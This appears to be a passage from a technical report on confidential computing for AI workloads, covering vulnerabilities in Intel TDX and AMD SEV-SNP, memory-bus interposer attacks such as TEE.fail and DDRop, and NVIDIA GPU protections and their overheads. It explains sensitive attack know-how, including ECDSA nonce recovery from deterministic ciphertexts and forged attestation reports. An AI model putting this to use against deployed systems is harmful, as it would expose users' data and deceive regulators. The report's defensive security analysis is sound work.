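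Google's second review, in 2025, lasted five months. *Intel and Google Complete Joint Security Review of TDX* (2026) reports 35 areas for improvement besides the five vulnerabilities. According to CRN's *Intel*, the worst of the five, which allowed a full compromise, was again related to live migration. Microsoft had concentrated on that feature only about a year earlier. The Google team had better tools for finding mistakes, including a working TDX server for live tests and Google's Gemini model to help analyse the code. The flaw also suggests that one careful review is not enough to rule out vulnerabilities in a complicated feature.

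All three reviews had limits. Both reviews of version 1.5 left out MCHECK, the Intel firmware that confirms a server's configuration before TDX can be used. Hania and colleagues noted that every component they examined relies on it. Swidowski and colleagues could not get its source code and called its operation "undocumented, closed source, and complex". They also left out attacks that reveal which parts of memory a CVM uses, although other researchers have published side-channel attacks on TDX.

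### Can patches keep up?

Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* concedes that no product can be absolutely secure, but argues that more outside reviewers make it stronger. Intel also gives each trusted component a security version number, which it updates after fixing a vulnerability and includes in attestation reports. A checker can then reject a machine with old firmware, provided that old firmware cannot report a new number.

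These numbers matter because a customer who distrusts the host can't rely on its assurances. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* said that Google had already fixed the Fabricked flaw on its servers and that customers needed to do nothing. A customer who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting Google needs evidence of that fix from the hardware.

Some evidence supports the defenders of confidential computing. Researchers reported the AMD attacks to the company before publishing them, and Google found no sign that anyone had used the 2025 TDX flaws against its customers. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI acknowledges the vulnerabilities and the lack of security certifications but still finds that the technology provides significant defence in depth. That seems right for a company that would otherwise use an ordinary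 virtual machine, because a hostile host now has to find an unpatched flaw first.

But between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least seven attacks, about one every two months, by which a malicious host could break into SEV-SNP machines: RMPocalypse, StackWarp, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus, Mior and Skyfall. In February 2026, *CVE-2025-29939* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, described another way for a privileged attacker to write to the RMP during set-up.

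Intel's record is similar. Its *2025.2 IPU* (2025) disclosed a medium-severity locking error in the TDX module in August 2025. Intel announced further high-severity flaws in the module in February 2026 and another high-severity set in August 2026. It issued two more advisories that same day for Xeon 6 processors that use TDX. In November, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported more than 200 vulnerabilities across Intel and AMD products, including critical ones in TDX software, with some fixes still pending or unavailable.

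A high count can reflect closer scrutiny as well as worsening hardware. One group at ETH Zurich produced several of the AMD attacks after it began studying the Infinity Fabric, and its discoveries may slow once it has worked through the obvious weaknesses. Intel's count is partly due to its inviting people to look for flaws. But neither company's record yet shows that the flaws are running out.

The problem of delay is harder for the defenders to answer. A version number helps only after the vendor has learned of a flaw, fixed it and told checkers to reject the old version. AMD had received reports of Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus by the end of September 2025, but the public did not learn of Fabricked until April 2026. During those months, a customer who checked every version number could not have known to ask about Fabricked, and an attacker who had found the same flaw independently would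 have had no reason to report it.

Vendors can also be wrong about which products are safe. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD first said two of the Transient Scheduler Attacks of July 2025 did not affect its Zen 5 processors, then said 16 months later that they did. Google had already blocked attacks between virtual machines, but to protect programs inside a virtual machine, customers still had to install a new guest kernel and fully stop and restart the machine. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed a related third flaw only in its unstable branch.

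Patches also cannot undo earlier attacks. A company cannot recall a stolen copy of its model's weights the way it can replace a stolen password. Old attestation reports also become less trustworthy. A regulator with SEV-SNP reports from the summer of 2025 could not tell from the reports alone whether the host had used RMPocalypse to forge them.

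## Encrypted memory and attackers with access to the server

AMD and Intel fixed most of the flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX with new firmware. Firmware cannot stop an attacker with access to the wires between the processor and its memory modules, because the weakness is in the encryption method, which is built into the chip's circuits. The attacker needs an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and observes or interferes with the traffic. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published at least four attacks of this kind on Intel and AMD servers, using equipment that cost between about $50 and $1,000.

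### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

Encryption by itself provides only confidentiality, which means that an attacker cannot read what a program stores in memory. People often assume that "encrypted memory" also prevents an attacker from changing the data. Integrity and freshness are separate guarantees. Integrity means that the processor will detect any change to the stored data, and freshness means that data read from memory is the latest version written, not an old copy.

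An attacker who can't read encrypted memory can still do harm by restoring an old copy of it. Suppose a program locks an account after five wrong passwords and keeps the number of failures in encrypted memory. An attacker copies the ciphertext while the number is zero, makes four wrong guesses, and puts the old ciphertext back. The processor decrypts it to zero, and the attacker can start guessing again. A simple integrity check would not detect this, because the processor did write that ciphertext, only earlier.

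Intel's original SGX, on PC processors, provided all three guarantees. *SecScale* (2024), which proposes a new design for servers, explains that the older chips kept a counter for each block of protected memory and used it in the encryption, so each write was effectively encrypted with a new key. Check codes and a tree of further counters protected these counters, and the top of the tree stayed inside the chip, out of an attacker's reach.

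The tree adds more overhead as memory grows. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel wanted to expand encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, a 2,048-fold increase. Each extra level in the SGX tree covers eight times as much memory, so the tree would have needed about four more levels (8³ is 512 and 8⁴ is 4,096). The processor would have had more counters to fetch and check, and the counters would have taken up memory that cloud providers wanted to rent out. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025), by Johnson, Makaram and colleagues at Intel, explains that the company removed the tree from the server version. Encryption then added only a small delay to each memory operation.

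Intel first published that paper in March 2021. The server version was still meant to provide all three guarantees against hostile software, with the help of other checks. Against hostile hardware, Johnson and colleagues list neither integrity nor protection from replayed data. They say secrecy holds only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data.

TDX and SEV-SNP make much the same trade. The table shows what each design guarantees against someone with access to the memory wires.

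| Design | Secrecy | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX, on PCs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SGX on servers | Only if the attacker cannot watch the data change | No | No |
| TDX, default mode | Only if the attacker cannot watch the data change | No | No |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity mode | Only if the attacker cannot watch the data change | Yes, except against old data | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Only if the attacker cannot watch the data change | No | No |

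In TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode, the processor stores a short check value with each line of memory. According to Intel (2026), this value depends on the encrypted data, its address, a secret key and a mark showing whether the line belongs to a TEE. It doesn't depend on a counter or a date, so an old line with its old check value still passes the check. The check values also take up space that servers otherwise use for correcting memory errors, which makes the server less reliable and gives operators a reason to leave the mode off.

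### What equal ciphertexts reveal

Without counters, the encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

In this example, a CVM repeatedly stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address. The ciphertexts are made up and much shorter than real ones.

| Write | Data in the CVM | What an observer sees on the wires |
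|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 7C1A |
| 2 | No | 7C1A |
| 3 | Yes | E390 |
| 4 | No | 7C1A |

The observer cannot decrypt 7C1A but can see that the third answer differed from the others. If they find out from another source that the first answer was "no", they know all four and can read every later answer at that address. With a counter in the encryption, the observer would see four unrelated ciphertexts and learn nothing about the answers.

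This exposes data with few possible values, but not arbitrary memory, because a 16-byte block has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to list in a dictionary. The calculation behind a common type of digital signature is vulnerable because it handles its secrets in small pieces that each have few possible values.

In that scheme (ECDSA), the signer picks a new secret number k for each signature and publishes two numbers, r and s, where

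s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n.

Here h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, and n is a public constant. Everyone can see r, s and h, so anyone who learns k can solve for the private key: d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n. To calculate r, the program usually cuts k into chunks of a few bits and looks up each chunk in a table it has just built. If the chunks are four bits long, for example, the table has only 16 entries. Chuang and colleagues recorded a dictionary of ciphertexts for the table's entries and matched each looked-up value against it to recover k, chunk by chunk, from a single signature.

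### From WireTap and Battering RAM to TEE.fail

The first two attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel (2025) describes WireTap, developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, as a passive attack that used a dictionary of ciphertexts to read data from SGX. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack took less than 45 minutes and produced a key that could be used to forge SGX attestation reports.

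Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, was an active attack in which the interposer could also redirect the processor to a different place in memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device cost $50 and behaved normally until the attacker flipped a switch. According to Keysight (2025), the team recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine on AMD servers and replayed it while starting a malicious one. AMD's secure processor then attested that the malicious machine was legitimate. Neither attack directly affected newer servers with DDR5 memory.

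TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5 in October 2025. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, and some companies had argued that only well-equipped laboratories could carry out the attack. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attacker must also control the host's software, which the usual threat model assumes.

On Intel servers, one small enclave holds the key that Intel certifies for each machine, and both SGX and TDX attestation depend on it. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine with Intel's best security rating, "UpToDate", so a customer who rejected machines with old firmware would still have accepted it. With the key, the team could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, even one without a TEE. The Ritual engineer's essay reports that one forged report passed Intel's standard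 checks with the top rating even though its measurements were nonsense.

The team then tried the forgery on AI software using dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX machines. They combined their forged TDX evidence with an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. The NVIDIA report came from a genuine GPU, but that GPU wasn't protecting the work. A user who checked the evidence before typing in a medical question would have sent it to a machine whose operator could read everything.

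Better protection for Intel's signing enclave would not have been enough to prevent these attacks. In a separate test on Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its transactions private, Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from the application's own enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. They also extracted signing keys from a CVM on a recent AMD processor. AMD's ciphertext hiding did not prevent this because it does not protect against someone reading traffic on the memory bus.

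### DDRop

In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues presented DDRop, an interposer that makes a memory module discard chosen writes, without the attacker having to read any secrets from the wires. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, and the processor receives no error. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding design and assembly. DDRop runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which an alert operator might notice. After a short visit to install the device, the attacker can do everything else in software.

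DDRop works against SEV-SNP, TDX, and the server version of SGX. On Intel, the team used DDRop to interfere with the TDX module while it set up page tables. The module normally clears a new table by writing empty entries to it. When DDRop dropped those writes, the table kept old data that the team had prepared, and the attacker's CVM could then reach any address in the server's memory.

The damage depends on the TDX mode. In the default mode, the attacker can read another customer's protected memory or, as in the Mior attack on AMD, switch that customer's CVM into debug mode and copy its memory in readable form. Each attempt to switch the CVM into debug mode has a 50 per cent chance of working. The attacker can then restore the original data, leaving the victim's attestation unchanged. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes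 that the researchers demonstrated both results only in the default mode. Cryptographic integrity mode would block such tampering between CVMs, because data written under one machine's key fails the integrity check under another's.

The same mode does not stop an attacker from forging the launch measurement of a CVM they own. The attacker starts a machine containing a backdoor, replaces its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program, and requests an attestation report. Since the records use the attacker's own key, the check passes, and the TDX module signs the false measurement. As with Mior, a developer could use the forged report to deceive a regulator. Revoking keys would not help the regulator, because nobody has stolen a key and a genuine, fully updated processor signs the report in the normal way.

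### Whose problem is the operator?

Intel and AMD have said they do not intend to mitigate these attacks. Responding to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption and declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the DDR5 version did not change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations.

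The vendors published these limits, Intel in 2021, and outsiders had noticed them. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (June 2025) warned that the exclusion forces users to trust the place where their machine is kept. Memory encryption still protects against some physical attacks, such as a thief removing a memory module and reading it later.

The researchers object that the operator, who always has physical access, is the party many customers are trying to exclude. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs "with the explicit goal of avoiding operator trust". De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways an attacker might get the brief access DDRop needs, including a dishonest technician, tampering during delivery, and a legal order. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of a TEE as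 separating whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it. An interposer undoes that separation because the chip's security then depends on how well its operator guards the building.

This may be acceptable to a customer of a large cloud provider. The Ritual engineer describes six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, including armed guards and biometric checks. An employee would have to get an interposer past them, fit it to a live server and collect the results, probably with help from colleagues who might report it. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, as calling attempts to remove the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model. In Glaze's view, the technology's real value is that it makes forcing a provider to hand over customer data too expensive, and a provider that stole from its customers would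 risk its whole business.

That argument fails when the operator is also the prover. An AI developer with its own data centre already has physical access to the servers, and fooling a regulator might be worth far more to it than $159. Good security at one data centre also doesn't protect customers from impostors. With a key from any compromised Intel server, someone can produce a convincing report at home and claim it came from a cloud provider.

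### Checking where a machine is

An ordinary attestation report identifies the software and the chip but not the building the server is in, so, the Ritual engineer writes, a TDX report from a server at the French hosting company OVH is "indistinguishable from one produced in an attacker's garage".

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a security chip that records what a server loads at start-up and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its buildings, and the customer requests reports from both the TPM and the CVM. The two reports alone aren't enough, because an attacker could run the CVM in a private laboratory and forward the TPM request to an honest server in the cloud. The design therefore compares measurements that should appear in both reports. When one customer rents the whole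 server, it also ties the CVM's report to a key that the TPM releases only if the host has loaded the expected software.

Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the provider's physical security part of the TCB. They think the risk to a provider's reputation deters it from tampering with its own servers. On ordinary rented CVMs, the provider also runs and certifies a software version of the TPM, so the location evidence itself depends on the provider's honesty. The customer must also trust the TPM's maker and assume that nobody altered the server before it arrived. The method works best when the operator and the prover are different companies, because a developer's certification of its own building adds no independent evidence.

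### Lists of approved machines

Another approach is to approve individual processors by their unique identifiers. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a system in which an organisation signs the identifiers of the machines it controls. A checker verifies the usual attestation report and then confirms that the organisation has signed the identifier in it. This adds about five milliseconds. An attacker with a key from an unapproved machine fails the check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier.

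Intel now supplies a similar tool, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for SGX and TDX. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies them in SEV-SNP reports. All three methods require the customer to trust the organisation's guards, staff and suppliers, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. That is a serious gap, because an insider who extracted the key from one approved server could use it elsewhere to impersonate that server. The checker would find the identifier on the list and accept the forged reports until somebody noticed the theft and revoked the approval.

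A regulator could ask outsiders to keep the list instead. The Proof of Cloud Alliance is building a register of machines whose locations its members have verified, and a majority must approve each addition. The customer then trusts the alliance's members rather than one company. But an inspector can confirm only what was there during the visit, and an owner could fit an interposer the next day. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, human inspection was the only part of the scheme in operation, and continuous monitoring was still planned.

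Blockchain networks were the first to face this choice, because many of them let anyone with a valid attestation report join. After WireTap and TEE.fail, every network that published a response either restricted membership to approved operators or said that it already did. A reader of the essay asked whether its advice meant that TEEs do not work and people should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer replied that large providers can supply the physical custody that attestation does not provide, but conceded that a government could still compel them to cooperate.

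If several operators run the same computation and compare results, one honest operator is enough to expose a false answer. This can reduce the need to trust any one operator for integrity, but it makes the model's weights harder to keep secret, because someone could steal them from any operator that holds a copy.

### Bringing freshness back

Only a change to the hardware would let customers stop relying on the operator's guards. If the processor encrypted every write with a new counter value, repeated data would no longer produce repeated ciphertext, so TEE.fail could not use a dictionary of known ciphertexts. A protected tree of counters would let the processor detect old data, so DDRop's dropped writes would trigger an error.

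An update cannot add this to existing servers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the encryption engine. Chuang and colleagues expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future and call for more research into combining freshness with large memories. *SecScale* is one attempt at this, but Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix, and notes that Intel dropped the older, safer form of SGX partly because it was slow.

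Customers with such a chip would still have to trust that its maker built the counters and the tree correctly. They would also have to assume that nobody could open the chip and read its secrets directly, since freshness protects only data that leaves the chip.

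## How the protection is extended to GPUs

The interposers that defeated TDX and SEV-SNP fit into a memory module's socket, which a data-centre GPU doesn't have. Its memory sits in stacks beside the processor, inside one sealed package. NVIDIA considers this memory safe from everyday physical attack tools and leaves it unencrypted, so the GPU can work on readable weights and prompts at full speed. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog) attributes this judgement to the wiring inside the package, which is so small that an attacker is unlikely to be able to intercept or change the data. The judgement assumes that the attack would be hard, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes anyone who opens the package.

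The data still has to reach the GPU through a server that the attacker may control. A CVM can protect data from most untrusted devices by encrypting it first, since a disk or network card can store or forward ciphertext without reading it. But a GPU has to multiply the prompt by the weights, and Gu and colleagues point out that it needs both in plaintext in its own memory to do so. The GPU therefore needs its own TEE and a protected connection to the CVM.

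### One prompt, there and back

Suppose that a user sends a medical question to a model whose weights are already on an H100. The question takes this route:

1. The inference engine decrypts the question in the CVM's private memory and turns the text into numbers.
2. NVIDIA's CUDA library encrypts the numbers with a key it shares with the GPU. It adds an authentication tag, a short code that reveals any later change.
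3. The processor does not let the GPU read the CVM's private memory. The library therefore puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the GPU and the host can read.
4. A copy engine, a GPU circuit that moves data, fetches the ciphertext over the PCIe bus. It checks the tag and decrypts the numbers into the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.
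5. The CVM sends protected commands to start the calculation, and the GPU runs the model on the plaintext.
6. A copy engine encrypts the resulting token and writes it to the staging buffer, where the CVM collects it, checks its tag and decrypts it.

The last two steps repeat for each token of the answer. The weights and the model's working memory of the conversation normally stay on the GPU throughout. The GPU also stops its own programs from moving data out of the protected region. Once a computing circuit has used that region, any access it makes to memory outside the region causes a fault.

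Part of this account is inference, because the CUDA library is closed source. Gu and colleagues replaced the encryption library that CUDA calls with a modified copy and watched which keys it used. Asad and Grunseid ran a similar check on a Blackwell GPU. While the GPU sent back 8.25 GiB of data, they counted 17,505 calls to the decryption function, covering 8.44 GiB. This is good evidence that most of the data crosses the bus encrypted. The evidence for the start commands is weaker. NVIDIA states that it encrypts and signs them, but Gu and colleagues could offer only what they call reasoned speculation about the commands that CUDA sends.

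### Starting the GPU

The host turns confidential mode on and then resets the GPU. During the reset, the firmware wipes the GPU's memory and sets up a firewall, and only then opens the PCIe connection. The host is untrusted, but it gains little by leaving the mode off, because the GPU's attestation report would show that the mode is off.

Several small processors inside the GPU then start one after another. The order is FSP, GSP, then SEC2, according to an NVIDIA engineer's post that Gu and colleagues cite.

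The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware for the next processor. The NVIDIA driver, running in the CVM, places that firmware in unprotected memory, where the host could tamper with it. The FSP copies the firmware into the GPU before checking NVIDIA's signature, so tampering before the copy causes the check to fail, and later changes to the unprotected memory have no effect.

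The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and takes instructions only from the NVIDIA driver.

The Secure Processor (SEC2) checks signed commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory that programs have finished with. It probably also creates the protected region and produces the attestation report. NVIDIA's patents assign both of these jobs to SEC2, but its engineers said in a talk that the FSP handles attestation and the switch to confidential mode. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved the work from one to the other. They argue that this doesn't affect security, because a customer has to trust both. The startup order may also be changing, because the driver's code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell.

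When the customer finishes, the host resets the GPU again. The GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before anyone else can use it.

### Forty-four keys and their counters

The driver and the GSP agree on a master secret through SPDM, a standard protocol that lets a device prove its identity and set up an encrypted session. On an H100, they derive 44 session keys from this secret.

| Engine | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
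|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | One encryption key and one signing key each for user programs, the kernel and memory wiping | 6 |
| Copy engines | Data in each of two directions, for user programs and for the kernel, on eight engines (2 × 2 × 8) | 32 |

Separate keys limit the damage from a leak. A program that exposes its own copy-engine key does not expose the kernel's traffic, although anyone who obtains the master secret can derive every key. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so all six of its keys protect data going to it, and the signals it sends back are unprotected.

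Encryption and tags alone would not stop the host from saving an old message and sending it again. Each channel through a copy engine therefore keeps two counters, one for each direction, and the sender mixes the current count into the encryption. Suppose the host records message 7 and resends it when the GPU expects message 8. The GPU checks the tag using 8, but the CVM made it using 7, so the check fails and the GPU rejects the message. TDX and SEV-SNP do not provide this freshness for main memory, so a prompt is better protected against replay on its way to the GPU than in the CVM's own memory.

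### The firewall

On an ordinary server, the host can read and write a GPU's memory and the control registers that hold its settings through address ranges that the GPU exposes on the PCIe bus. Confidential mode blocks the host's access to all of the protected memory and most of the registers.

Gu and colleagues tested this by acting as the attacker. Their program read the H100's whole 16-megabyte register range in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a value. With the mode on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, 0.19 per cent returned an error code, and 1,042 positions, about 0.02 per cent, still returned a value. The host needs some registers to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA has not published what most of them do, so outsiders cannot judge whether those 1,042 are harmless.

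Confidential mode also switches off the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. Developers need the counters to find out why a program is slow, so NVIDIA offers a third mode, DevTools, which turns them back on and disables the security protections. This mode is therefore unsafe for secret data, even though programs run much as they do in confidential mode.

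### Native support and bridging

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call NVIDIA's approach "native support" because the accelerator (a chip specialised for AI work, such as a GPU) provides its own isolation, encryption and attestation. On the H100, data passes through two TEEs. The CVM decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the GPU.

A native design would have only one TEE, with the decryption key available only inside the accelerator. The server's processor would pass along ciphertext it could not read. This would be a large improvement because it would remove the CVM's operating system, with its millions of lines of code, from the TCB for confidentiality. The accelerator would then have to do all the work on readable data, including the jobs that the inference engine now does in the CVM. NVIDIA's current design does not allow this because the driver in the CVM holds the session keys.

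An accelerator without native support can instead be protected by bridging, which attaches it to a TEE on the CPU. The CPU or hypervisor reserves the connection so that only the TEE can use the accelerator. Gu and colleagues mention two such research systems. SAGE used an SGX enclave to check and attest the GPU. HIX changed the connection between the CPU and the GPU, but it does not protect against hardware attacks on the PCIe bus or the GPU's memory.

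Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging is "not airtight", because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. An operator who could tap the bus could read the prompts and weights. An accelerator without a certified key cannot sign its own report, so a checker has only the CPU's evidence about it. Bridging might be good enough for older accelerators in a well-guarded cloud data centre, but it would be a poor choice for a regulator checking a developer that owns the server.

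### Doing without the staging buffer

The staging buffer is slow and complicates the software, because programmers have to decide each time which data to encrypt and can miss some. A newer approach, Trusted I/O, lets the CVM admit a device into its trusted area. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the two standards behind it. TDISP sets the rules for admitting the device, and IDE encrypts the traffic on the PCIe bus in hardware. The CPU and the GPU must support both standards, and any switch between the CPU and the GPU must be able to carry the encrypted traffic.

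With Trusted I/O, once the CVM accepts the GPU, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly. Intel's version therefore includes the GPU in the CVM's TCB. A compromised H100 exposes only what the program has sent to it, but a compromised GPU using Trusted I/O could also reach the parts of the CVM's memory that the processor has opened to it.

Trusted I/O is not yet in ordinary use on NVIDIA's GPUs. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's release notes for its 590 driver still listed only the staging-buffer method for both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux 6.19 added the first parts of the operating system's support for trusted I/O in February 2026. In June, Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, was still waiting for the rest.

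NVIDIA made the first commercial GPU with confidential computing. AMD and Intel have published designs for the processor's side of Trusted I/O, AMD's called SEV-TIO and Intel's called TDX Connect. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer confidential virtual machines or enclaves in their clouds, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic gave only the H100 as an example of an accelerator with native support. Researchers have also designed protection for two other kinds of AI chip, IPUs and NPUs, whose hardware they had more freedom to change.

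### From one GPU to a rack

A large model does not fit in the 80 GB of memory on one H100, so several GPUs share the work and exchange partial results many times a second over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

NVIDIA's Hopper generation has a mode called Protected PCIe, which NVIDIA describes as placing eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them under one CVM. To save time, this mode encrypts traffic between the CVM and the GPUs but not traffic between GPUs, so an attacker who could tap the NVLink connections could read what the GPUs send each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) states that confidential computing did not yet support more than one GPU, but this claim, taken from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues, was out of date because NVIDIA had already released Protected PCIe.

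Blackwell closes this gap with circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the software came later than the chips. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that NVLink disappeared from a confidential machine with eight GPUs. The user was promised support in a later release, and eight-GPU systems were later confirmed in the thread to work with the 590 driver. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid published measurements from a server with eight B200s. In July, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed support for up to eight GPUs, with encrypted NVLink, on its B200 and B300 servers.

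NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack of equipment, as one security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer confidential computing at that scale.

Ansari's broader objection still applies, because training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs. On Blackwell, the protected area does not extend beyond a single server. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly over the network, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go through each server's CPU and the slower encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds. For now, eight GPUs are enough to serve many large models, but a developer could not use a single protected domain of that size to vouch for a whole frontier training run.

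### What the protection costs

Confidential mode slows data copying far more than it slows calculations. Yang and colleagues ran a set of standard programs on an H100 NVL with Intel TDX. The GPU's own work took 0.48 per cent longer on average, but copying data took 5.8 times as long on average and nearly 20 times as long in the worst case. The fastest copy ran at 3.03 GB per second, just under the 3.36 GB per second at which one processor core could encrypt data. At the copying speed, 70 GB of weights would take about 23 seconds to load. This delay hardly matters for a model that then runs for days. But in programs that leave the system to move data back and forth automatically while they run, GPU work slowed by a factor of 189 on average.

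A chatbot moves little data once the weights have loaded, but it sends the GPU a great many small commands. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that each command took 15.7 microseconds with the protection on and 3.45 with it off, a difference of 12.25. They then ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, on an inference engine called vLLM, which sends about 185 commands for each round of tokens. The extra time should therefore be

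185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds.

The measured rounds took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, so the model lost a third of its speed. Most of this loss is avoidable, because the software can record a series of commands once and replay it as a single command. In a simplified test program, replaying the whole series this way cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

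A second avoidable loss comes from the GPU waiting for data to be copied to the CPU. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while the last one is still being copied, but in confidential mode many of these transfers block the program. SGLang, another inference engine, lost 34 to 39 per cent of its speed this way. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread nearly eliminated the loss in most tests, though those tests used a different model.

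The slowdown from encrypting NVLink is harder to avoid. Encryption lowers the speed of large copies between GPUs by about 11 per cent and raises the delay for a short message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The overall slowdown depends on the job. On eight B200s, the 229-billion-parameter model MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4 per cent of its speed with 256-token answers but only 1.1 per cent with 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange the most data while they read the prompt, and a longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens.

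| Task and model | Hardware | Setting | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training six image-recognition networks | H100 NVL | 64 images at a time | 24% less throughput on average | Yang and colleagues |
| The same | H100 NVL | 1,024 images at a time | 7.3% less throughput on average | Yang and colleagues |
| Inference, Qwen3-8B | One B200 | SGLang without the patch | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
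| Inference, Qwen2.5-72B | One B200 | SGLang with the patch, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 | Four B200s | 2,048-token answers | 1.5% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same | Eight B200s | 2,048-token answers | About 3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, Qwen3.5-397B | HGX B300 server | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% less throughput | NVIDIA |
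| Training a 41-billion-parameter model | Eight B200s | 16-bit numbers | 13% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same | Eight B200s | 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |

Only two of the 14 settings in NVIDIA's own table reached the 98 per cent of normal performance that the company advertises, and the median loss was 3.5 per cent. That is still a small loss for a company that needs the protection. NVIDIA and Confidential.ai both have a commercial interest in low figures, but the university team also found that the slowdown comes from moving data and issuing commands, not from the calculations.

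Protection slows training more because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step. Using 8-bit numbers normally saves time, but it makes the relative slowdown worse because it shortens the calculations without shortening the encrypted exchanges, which then take up more of each step. In these tests, the protected model trained more slowly with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, at 18.0 seconds a step against 15.8. Asad and Grunseid therefore recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training on eight GPUs, and they regard the remaining slowdown as a hardware limit that better software will not remove.

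## What outside tests of the GPU have found and what they cannot reach

Anyone with a Blackwell server can measure how much confidential mode slows a program. Checking whether the mode keeps the host out is harder, because a program can leak its data and still give the right answers. Outsiders have to test NVIDIA's security claims one at a time. Some have held up against researchers' attempts to break them, and some have failed. Outsiders cannot test the others, because closed firmware or software enforces them and nobody outside NVIDIA can watch it run.

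A claim that outsiders cannot test may well be true, but customers have only NVIDIA's word for it. A claim that passed one test may still fail with a later driver or against a more inventive attacker.

### The IBM and Ohio State study

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, presented their study at the 2026 MLSys conference on machine-learning systems. Their server had eight H100s and two AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Confidential mode on that server did not support several GPUs at once, so all their results come from a single H100 attached to a CVM. They tested two CVMs, one with version 550 of NVIDIA's driver and one with version 570.

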